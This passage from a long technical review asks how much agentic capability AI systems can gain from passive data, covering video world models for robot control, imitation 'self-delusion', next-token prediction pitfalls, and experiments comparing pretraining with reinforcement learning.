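| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo had far more action data, so the comparison suggests that video and planning can make up for a shortage of it. But a large amount of video isn't enough on its own. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA trained on 20 million hours, and ran it in the same kind of loop. It reached target positions in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. Slow planning may be part of the reason. Because Cosmos generates video, it took four minutes to choose each action even with only 80 candidates, so its search was much less thorough.

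People also did more of the planning than the table suggests. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three goal photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. At each step it looked only one action ahead and chose whichever action would make the scene most like the current goal photograph. If it had received only the last photograph, it would have had to plan the whole sequence. The trials allowed 18 steps, so even with ten options at each step there would be 10¹⁸ sequences to compare. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is an obstacle to long plans, as are prediction errors that accumulate from step to step. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

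The system used the internet video to learn how to describe scenes and the 62 hours to learn the effects of commands, and it chose actions by search. None of this involved a reward. The system has some agentic capability, but only over short stretches, and a person has to break the task into pieces.

### Generating the video and the actions together

Searching through hundreds of candidates is slow. A *world action model* avoids the search by predicting what will happen and what the robot should do as part of the same process. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one from NVIDIA called DreamZero. It receives an instruction such as "untie the shoelace" together with recent camera images, and generates the next moments of video along with the motor commands to make them happen. The probability it learns splits into two parts:

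p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first part predicts more than physics. Given the instruction, it has to generate video of a robot carrying out the task, so it already determines what the robot will do, down to which end of the lace it pulls. The second part is inverse dynamics again, applied to the generated video. Internet video can help train the first part, but only robot recordings can train the second.

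Ye and colleagues started from Wan2.1, a publicly available video generator with 14 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot that people operated remotely in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They then tested it in new places with new objects. They scored most of their results by task progress, which gives partial credit to a robot that, for example, picks up the iron but never presses the shirt.

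On ten tasks that the robot data covered, DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress, compared with 27.4% for the best competing model. On ten tasks absent from the robot data, such as ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. The competitors were *vision-language-action models*, which are models trained on still images and text, then extended to produce motor commands. They had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data before Ye and colleagues added the same 500 hours. Versions without that earlier robot training made less than 1% progress on the new tasks.

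That last comparison is informative because both kinds of model had the same robot recordings but different passive data, which was video for DreamZero and still images and text for its competitors. It doesn't isolate the effect of the passive data, however, because DreamZero also had to predict future frames during its robot training and so learned more from the 500 hours of recordings.

Partial credit also makes the results look better than they are. DreamZero was tested on a different robot, a single Franka arm, with 20 kinds of task missing from its training data. It made 49% progress but completed the task in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two competitors completed 12.5% and 7.5%. Ye and colleagues observed that the competitors often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit on tasks they had no prospect of finishing.

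When DreamZero failed, the error was usually in the generated video, and the robot accurately carried out a bad plan. This suggests that the video prediction mostly determines what the robot does. The system didn't learn to choose actions from passive data alone, though, because the robot recordings also showed people operating robots purposefully, and training on them adjusted the video model itself.

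#### Keeping the video model free of actions

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents VERA, a system that separates video generation from robot control more cleanly. Its video model also has 14 billion parameters and never receives actions, even when the researchers adapt it to video of robots. The model generates a short video of the robot doing the task, and a separate inverse dynamics model for each robot converts the frames into commands.

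The researchers found that this conversion needs careful design. The obvious approach is a network that takes two frames and outputs the action between them. VERA's inverse dynamics model instead learns, for every pixel, how that pixel would move if each of the robot's controls changed slightly:

change in pixel position ≈ J × change in controls

For each pixel, J is a small matrix of learned numbers. Given two generated frames, a program measures how the pixels move between them and solves for the change in controls that best accounts for all the movements together.

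The researchers compared the two approaches in simulation, using the same video model for both. In pushing a block around a table, which needs only two controls, the plain network succeeded in 74.4% of attempts and VERA's version in 92.5%. The plain network never succeeded with a seven-control arm or a sixteen-joint hand, while VERA's version succeeded in 94% of attempts with the arm and 70% with the hand. Minecraft's keys and mouse are closer to the easy end of this range, so success at labelling game videos doesn't guarantee success with complicated bodies.

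The action data for this method doesn't have to show anyone pursuing a goal. A robot can generate it by moving at random, and the training data for the simulated hand's model included 401 recordings of random movement. The action data for the real Panda arm came from Droid.

On basic instructions to that arm, such as pushing or picking up a named object, DreamZero succeeded in 90% of attempts, VERA in 60% and a vision-language-action model in 30%. VERA's generated videos consistently showed the task being completed even when the robot failed, so the failures came from converting the video into commands. VERA did substantially better than the other two on instructions that required some reasoning, such as "push the button matching the wrench's color", where the others often went for the wrong object. The researchers suggest that training a video model to output actions weakens its reasoning.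 That is plausible, but VERA and DreamZero also started from different video models, which could explain some of the gap.

The same work directly measures what earlier video training contributes. On held-out robot video, a model trained only on robot recordings had a prediction error of 0.40. The error fell to 0.13 when training started from a general video generator, and to 0.10 when it started from one already adapted for planning. Some of these runs stopped early, and the figures don't measure success at tasks.

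#### Showing the robot what to do

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written instruction with a video of a person doing the task. One part of the model uses this video to predict what the robot's own camera will show next. Another part outputs commands based on that prediction, without receiving the video itself.

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 43 two-armed tasks and tested it on seven others. It succeeded in 47.0% of attempts, compared with 17.5% for LingBot-VA, an earlier world action model that received written instructions. Its success rate ranged from 84.9% for placing an empty cup to 9% for stacking three blocks. On a real two-armed Franka robot, it also outperformed LingBot-VA, succeeding in 53.3% of attempts at putting objects in containers (compared with 43.3%), 33.3% at moving three objects in a given order (compared with 10%) and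 16.7% at inserting two table legs (compared with 0%).

The human videos account for only part of this improvement. A version of Zero-WAM that used only written instructions reached 39.4% success in simulation, achieving about three quarters of the full gain over LingBot-VA. The researchers attribute this portion to a better balance of tasks in the robot data. The model also did not automatically learn to use a demonstration, because during training it could often predict the next moment from the robot's recent movement and ignore the person. The researchers countered this by also training it to predict several later moments. Without that training, success fell to 28.6%, below the version that used only written instructions.

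These results provide little evidence about what a system can learn from ordinary footage of people, because Zhou and colleagues produced the 74,200 human videos by machine from robot recordings that already had action labels.

### How much action data the systems used

| System | Video without actions | Data with actions | Form of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, from Assran and colleagues | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours | Photographs |
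| DreamZero, from Ye and colleagues | Web-scale video, hours not given | About 500 hours | Written instruction |
| VERA on the Panda arm, from *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* | Pretrained video generator, hours not given | 39,816 recordings | Written instruction |
| Zero-WAM, from Zhou and colleagues | Pretrained video generator, hours not given; 74,200 generated human videos | About 400,000 recordings per pass through the data | Human video or written instruction |

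V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 16,000 hours of passive video for every hour with actions. We can't calculate this ratio for the other rows because recordings vary too much in length to convert into hours. In every row, a user supplied the goal, so these experiments are evidence about agentic capability and don't show robots acquiring goals of their own.

### Does it matter whether the video shows agents?

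The answer probably depends on how the system uses the video. In V-JEPA 2's planning loop, the search chooses the actions and the model only has to predict their effects. Footage of falling rocks and rolling balls might teach much of the physics needed for those predictions. A world action model, however, has to generate a video of the task being done, such as untying a shoelace, and footage of rocks and balls doesn't show such tasks.

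Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero extra video, without actions, of nine tasks missing from its robot data. Twelve minutes of people doing the tasks raised average progress from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of another robot doing them raised it to 55.4%. The similar gains suggest that seeing the task matters more than whose body performs it. But the uncertainty is large, because each gain is less than 1.5 times its standard error if the measurements are independent. The experiment also had no comparison with video of the same objects moving without an agent.

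Assran and colleagues filtered a large collection of YouTube video to favour scenes resembling four datasets of human activity. Training on the filtered video raised a model's average score across six recognition tests by 1.4 percentage points, but five of the tests concerned human actions, and the filtering also removed poor-quality material. The researchers also trained a classifier on top of V-JEPA 2 to predict what a cook would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Models evidently learn something from passive video about what people do next, but neither result shows that this knowledge helps a robot to act.

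A direct test would be to train one video model on footage of people and animals and another on the same amount of footage of weather, water and falling objects, then give both the same robot data. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

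## What can a system not learn from watching alone?

Recordings can show every action a person took without showing why. A doctor's notes list the drug she prescribed but may not mention that the patient looked grey and could hardly stand. Recordings also cover only what people did, so a learner never finds out what would have happened if it had acted itself. Critics of passive training argue that these gaps prevent a predictor from becoming a competent agent, and that the usual way of training predictors makes the problem worse. Researchers have replied to most of these arguments, often with experiments.

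### Seeing an action is different from taking it

Suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors and a frog behind the other. An expert can see where the prize is and always opens that door. A system learns from thousands of recordings, which show the door she opened and what was behind it, but not how she knew. It learns that she opens the left door half the time, and that the prize is always behind the door she opens.

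The system now takes her place, but it can't see the prize. It imitates her by opening the left door with probability 1/2. Before it looks inside, it treats its own choice as if it were hers and applies Bayes' rule:

p(prize left | opened left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The calculation is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The system chose at random, so its choice is not evidence of where the prize is, and the probability should still be ½.

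*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), whose example uses boxes instead of doors, calls this mistake a self-delusion. To correct it, the paper treats the system's own actions as *interventions*, written do(a). Someone else's action can be evidence about its causes as well as its effects, but a system should learn only from the effects of its own interventions. It therefore leaves the probability of its own action out of Bayes' rule and keeps the probability of whatever the action revealed.

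The mistake can make a system ignore its own failures. Ortega and colleagues gave an imitator five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator, which doesn't know the best machine, tries the third one and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that the third machine, rather than any one of the others, is the best by six. The loss divides them by three, so the odds double even though the machine didn't pay out. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the odds fall to a third. Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of twenty attempts with each method. The imitator that treated its choices as the expert's settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while the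 other found the best machine in all three.

The same thing can happen when a language model writes. In the kettle example, a random draw settled what the customer wanted. This did no harm because no real customer had written the email, so it couldn't misstate anyone's wishes. But suppose a model learns from hotel reviews written by guests, and then writes "the pool was freezing" about a real hotel. It will continue as if somebody had been in the water, although the pool's temperature doesn't depend on what the model writes.

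Ortega and colleagues point out that neither a larger model nor more recordings of the same kind would remove this bias. The bias is small when the system can observe most of what the expert knew, for instance if a user pastes in the hotel's description of its pool. They also describe a way to remove it through training, in which the learner acts, the expert says what she would have done in the same situation, and the learner trains on her answer. This requires an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, if the learner opens the right-hand door and the recorded expert opened the left-hand one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which she opened the right-hand door doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem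 that would require assumptions about the hidden factors.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system that doesn't know where the prize is might still know how to find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn this from recordings. The first environment had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others in a pattern that changed with every episode. The system had five steps to set variables high or low and observe the effects. It then received an instruction to make one variable as large as possible.

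The learner was trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of an expert that tried each variable in turn and then used the results to choose the best action. D never influenced E in these recordings, even indirectly. The learner then had to maximise E by acting for itself in episodes where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It found the connection through its own experiments and came close to the maximum reward. It also chose the best action more often than simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or picking the variable most strongly correlated with E.

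The learner needed to run experiments when it was used. It did much worse when the researchers trained and tested it with a period of only watching the variables change instead. It also needed varied training data. The original recordings covered 1,277 patterns of influence, and with only 195, the learner did poorly on new patterns.

These results are compatible with the argument about delusions, because the expert in the recordings started out knowing as little as the learner and based its final action on results that the recordings also contained. What a system can learn from text may therefore depend on whether the writers show how they found things out. A forum thread in which someone tries three fixes for a printer and reports each result resembles the recordings with five variables, while a one-line answer from a technician who has already inspected the printer resembles the recordings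 with two doors.

In a second environment, learners did much better when they were also trained to predict written explanations. The learner saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in one of these features. The relevant feature varied by episode, so the learner had to experiment by changing the objects. An explanation might be that a choice was correct because the object had a unique shape. In another test, the correct object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the learner couldn't tell from the recorded choices which feature mattered. When the researchers later separated the features, learners that had predicted explanations about shape chose by shape.

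Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of this game to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of two, and in the test game the relevant feature was the third. The model could solve such games only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers also helped it considerably by choosing the best of ten prompts for each test and having it pick its actions from short lists.

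The experiments were partly a response to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen and colleagues replied that recorded data can include interventions, such as the experiments described in scientific papers. But they explicitly did not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden causes pose no problem for it. They expected systems with some active training to develop more reliable strategies. Their environments were simple, and they left open whether the result extends to settings with many variables or feedback loops.

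### A puzzle that defeats next-token prediction

Even when the data contains everything a learner needs, its training objective may not lead it to learn the right thing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a small puzzle. Several arms extend from a central point, and each arm is a chain of numbered points. The prompt lists all the links between points in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that end. The puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the links backwards from the end, since only one link leads back from each point.

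During training, the model sees all the correct earlier points on the path when it predicts the next one. Once it has the first point on the arm, it can find each later point by looking up a single link. Models learn this shortcut quickly, and it lets them predict almost every token correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

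Only the first point requires looking ahead, which leaves the model very little to learn from. A backward trace with one wrong step usually gives a wrong answer, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If each of l steps has c possible procedures, the model may have to search through cˡ combinations to find the one that works.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 of these puzzles until they made no errors on the training set. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing an arm at random, or about 20% accuracy with five arms. When the researchers supplied a wrong first point, the models almost always followed that arm to its end. But models could learn the puzzle when trained on paths written in reverse order. Training on reversed paths is just as passive, so the puzzle shows a weakness in one combination of data and objective, not that a model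 must act to learn to look ahead.

Later work supports this reading. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that models trained to predict several future tokens at once did better on path-finding, arithmetic and logic puzzles than models trained to predict one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on the puzzle with arms for a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) improved a model's results on mazes and Sudoku by having it run several steps ahead internally before committing to certain tokens. The ordinary objective can also work if the training data changes. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), researchers inserted future subgoals into the training text, and models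 then solved longer versions of the puzzle with arms.

Even smaller changes can make the puzzle learnable with next-token prediction. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) did this by, for example, sometimes naming a point partway along an arm as the destination, or by mixing arms of different lengths. He argues that these changes work because they give the model easier versions of the problem to build on. But his puzzles had at most five arms and 15 points per arm, and every method stopped working reliably as the puzzles grew.

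The failure also depends on whether the model has memorised the information or is reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a model to memorise the links of a single very large graph, along with some of its complete paths. The model could then write paths it had never seen in full. Its internal representations reflected how far apart points were in the graph, even for points that never appeared together in training, which made paths easier to find. A model may therefore plan better with facts it has memorised than with facts it has just read in a prompt.

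### Looking ahead in real language models

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same weakness would produce dull stories, because a writer must plan the backstory that helps resolve a conflict before introducing the conflict. Frydenlund doubted that the weakness would matter much in complex tasks. None of them tested this on stories, but other researchers have studied a simpler case, in which a model has to prepare for a rhyme.

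In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions of almost all of them. They altered a model's internal activations at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line, then let it write the second line normally. In one model, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself. In every model, the earlier words in the second line set up its rhyme to some extent. Given only the second line without its final word, the model supplied a suitable rhyme more often than chance.

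Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word also causes it to write words that lead up to that word. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" must continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". The largest Qwen-3 model whose internals they examined, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest ones always chose "a". In couplets, however, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

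In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information to choose its rhyme. The others kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line. This may explain part of Maar and colleagues' result, since altering a model's activations at that word changes what it later refers back to, whether or not it has made a plan. Next-token prediction evidently produces some lookahead over a few words, but these experiments don't show planning over hundreds of steps.

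### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

Much of the text on the web gives conclusions without the work behind them. A record of a game of Go, for example, lists the moves but not the players' reasons. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained on such text learn superficial patterns. A model that sees only "5 × 7 = 35" can memorise the answer, while one that sees the repeated additions has a better chance of learning to multiply. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning from the start of training, initially on simple artificial tasks, because a model choosing randomly among about 40,000 tokens in ordinary language would almost never write anything worth rewarding.

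Han and colleagues gave six models the rules of two obscure programming languages, along with example programs. In Befunge, none of the models could write a program to calculate factorials, which is easy in Python. In the other language, OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, scored 95% on writing programs to copy a string, while no other model exceeded 9%. But o1 almost never wrote a working program to sort five items, and it differed from the other models in other ways that may explain its higher score. All six models date from 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about current systems.

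A second experiment used Go on a small board. A program trained only by reinforcement learning won every game against one that imitated leading human players. It also won 66% of its games against a program trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. With a heavier penalty, that figure rose to 92%. Han and colleagues concede that the two approaches could end up playing equally well without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty accounts for at least some of the gap between them.

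Their third experiment used a small language model that could already identify perpendicular vectors with 89% accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. Training the model on questions with bare answers before reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy to 80%, because it had learned to answer without working through the problem. This supports the complaint about bare answers, but it is weak evidence against pretraining, because the most accurate version also started from a model pretrained on passive text.

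Han and colleagues also think that a predictor could learn more general methods from text that spells out the reasoning. They recommend reinforcement learning partly because such text is scarce and rewards can help generate it. But written reasoning is passive data like any other text. Worked solutions and accounts of debugging already supply some of it, so the problem is how much suitable data exists.

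### Small errors over long tasks

A common criticism, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made, is that a predictor's small errors add up. If a model makes a mistake at each token with probability ε, the probability that it produces T tokens without a mistake is

(1 − ε)ᵀ

A model with a 1% error rate per token has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens correctly. This calculation assumes that only one sequence is right and that the model can't recover from an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the calculation shows how a model can fail to carry out a plan, but not whether it has learned a good one. A surrounding program that checks the output and goes back after mistakes might still get a good result. If the program caught and corrected nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of writing all 200 tokens correctly would rise to 82%.

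An imitator's mistakes can also lead it into situations that the experts avoided. If the recorded drivers always stayed in the middle of their lane, a system that drifts towards the verge has no example of how to steer back. The DAgger method deals with this by letting the learner drive and asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger helps less as the learner's imitation becomes more accurate, whereas delusions remain even with perfect imitation. Recordings can also include recoveries. For example, forums contain many accounts of repairs that went wrong and what people did next.

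### Which limits are fundamental?

Some facts are impossible to learn from recordings, even in principle. If two situations produce identical recordings but respond differently to an action, a learner can't work out which one it is in, however much data or computation it has. Swapped arrow keys are an example, as is the prize when only the expert can see it. This limits what a system can know about its situation, but it can still learn from recordings how to investigate.

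Gaps in data coverage are less fundamental, because more data could help without the learner having to act. Useful additions could include text with worked reasoning, recordings of recovery from mistakes, or easier versions of a hard problem. Changing the prediction objective can also help, as the path-finding experiments showed. Comparing real models before and after reinforcement learning is one way to investigate how far existing text already fills these gaps.

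With a little interaction, a system can learn some things that watching alone could never teach it. One key press shows which way the character moves, and five experiments were enough for the learner that Lampinen and colleagues trained to learn what it needed. The system must still avoid treating its own choices as evidence about the world, or it may treat a loss at a slot machine as a reason to keep playing. A scaffold that runs a language model's commands and returns the results provides this interaction after training. Developers therefore can't rely on purely passive training to keep a system from learning what its recordings left out.

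## How much of today's agents' ability comes from pretraining?

Current agents are trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so we can't tell from their success how much each stage contributed. For example, LG trained EXAONE-4.0 with both reinforcement learning and long examples of tool use that included the results of running code, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

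Pretraining may create an agent's abilities, with later training making the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Alternatively, later training may create abilities the base model lacked. In both cases the finished agent would score higher than the base model, so comparing their average scores can't show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what they imply the base model could do with many attempts, a better way of choosing its outputs, or a handful of examples.

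### Counting attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. On a test that allows one attempt, it will nearly always fail. If the model has k attempts and a probability p of success in each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 256 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. The average of this probability over a set of problems is called *pass@k*.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 45% because it solves the first problem much more reliably, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

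Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer. For mathematics, the starting points were true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

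| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 harder competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version of it trained with rewards solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

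A base model could get some of these answers by luck, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On a set of school problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, so luck evidently explains little of its success there.

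On an easier set of problems, however, most of the reward-trained models scored slightly higher than the base model even at 256 attempts, by up to 1.2 percentage points. The training runs were short by the standards of leading developers, and Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

Pretraining may limit what reinforcement learning can add. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and a model that strays far from what it learned in pretraining mostly produces nonsense. Pretraining therefore makes useful rewards possible, but it may also keep the model searching close to what it already does.

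Training on another model's reasoning did not have this limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to predict reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and it clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. The trained model only predicted recorded text, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, as had the ant's demonstrator in the Google experiment on subgoals.

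### Better answers from an unchanged model

If rewards mostly make good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method that needs no training and no answer checker. It favours whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability, by sampling them in proportion to

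p(answer)^α

The researchers used α = 4, so an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

A more common method sharpens the probability of each token separately, which can make the model less likely to choose the most probable argument. Suppose an argument can begin with step A, which has one continuation, or step B, which has three. The complete argument through A has probability 0.4, and each of those through B has probability 0.2. Sharpening only the first step with α = 2 compares 0.4² with 0.6² and chooses A 31% of the time. Sharpening whole arguments takes account of where each step leads, so it compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2² and chooses A 57% of the time.

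A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated this distribution. Their program drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version, and is more likely to keep one that has a higher probability under the base model. The repeated rewriting uses nearly nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

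| Task, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | Sharpening each token | Sharpening whole answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, sharpening each token raised scores about two thirds as much as reinforcement learning did, and sharpening whole answers raised them 87% as much. The comparison in programming is less fair, because the model trained with reinforcement learning had practised only on mathematics. All these scores are based on one answer per question, so sharpening raised them by making good answers more frequent, not by allowing more attempts.

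This is strong evidence that pretraining had already created most of this ability, at least for short problems with definite answers. But none of the tasks involved acting, and the method relies on going back and rewriting, which an agent can't do once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

More recent base models show the same gap between what they can do and what they usually do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the examples in a prompt substantially change base models' scores on reasoning tests. It also reports that base models from two other companies' families, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, can solve difficult tasks without examples, though they seldom succeed.

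### When a few examples are enough

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with written reasoning. When the model was about to stop early, a program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue, which often led it to correct a mistake. The resulting system beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the small number of examples that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights.

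However, Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The written reasoning they trained it on came from Google's Gemini, and in a later version from DeepSeek-R1. The starting model needed little more training, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of its preparation had happened in pretraining.

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a similar claim about acting. They trained GLM-4.5, a large Chinese model, on 78 records of whole software and research projects that four doctoral students completed with GPT-5. The records included GPT-5's reasoning, its commands and the results. This training raised GLM-4.5's score from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program in stages. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised its score only to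 47.8%.

The 78 examples contain more training data than their number suggests, averaging about 42,000 tokens each, or 3.3 million in total. The benchmark is small, and one of its tasks, building a Gomoku game, closely resembles the sample request printed in the paper. If that request was among the training examples, the benchmark partly tested memory. The improvement was also much smaller on a collection of other tests, where the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0% without access to the command-line tools.

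The biggest problem for the first explanation is that GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it on a large number of synthetic records of agents doing tasks, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). The 78 projects may have brought out an ability the model already had, but that ability could have come from those records rather than from ordinary text.

### Tasks the starting model did not solve

A model can fail a test of acting because it gets too few attempts or too few steps in each attempt. For example, an agent with a search tool needs two searches to answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", one to find the director and another to find that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, it must guess one of the two facts, however many attempts it gets.

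In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the number of attempts and searches. They trained one copy of a model on 200 questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and trained another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then gave every model 64 attempts at each new problem, with up to five searches per attempt. As a control, they used mathematics problems, for which the models had no search tool and no training.

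| Problems, 100 of each kind | Starting model solved | Reward-trained model solved | Gained and lost through rewards | Imitator solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 73 |

The gap between the reward-trained model and the starting model widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new abilities when a task requires an agent to gather information in sequence.

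That conclusion rests on very few problems. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts also has a 53% chance of failing all 64, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. There is stronger evidence for the comparison with imitation. Of the ten dependent-search problems that only one of the two trained models solved, the reward-trained model solved nine. But the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had post-training.

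Zhai and colleagues' own explanation of the improvement also gives reason to question the word "new". They found that rewards made the model favour some of the strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement came from how it used the information it retrieved.

Other papers from 2026 differ on whether reinforcement learning can take models past the limits of their base models. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes those limits as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to the vast number of possible actions, scarce rewards and models learning from their own attempts, but also describes methods intended to get past the limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that reinforcement learning can succeed with a curriculum, which starts with easier problems. This could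 help because a model that never solves the hard problems receives no reward to learn from.

On long tasks, the distinction between bringing out an ability and creating one becomes hard to apply. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If later training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. No practical number of attempts at the whole task would have revealed this ability in the base model, even though it could already do each step half the time. Finding out what training created therefore requires testing the steps as well as the task. In the Google experiment, for example, the pretrained model could reach each subgoal but almost never completed a new series.

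### Putting agents into the training text

Some developers have concluded that ordinary text does not prepare a model well enough to act. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training is too hard for a general model because it has to learn how to act and how to match expert demonstrations at the same time. They therefore added a stage of next-token prediction between pretraining and post-training, using about 300 billion tokens of agent data and related text, and applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

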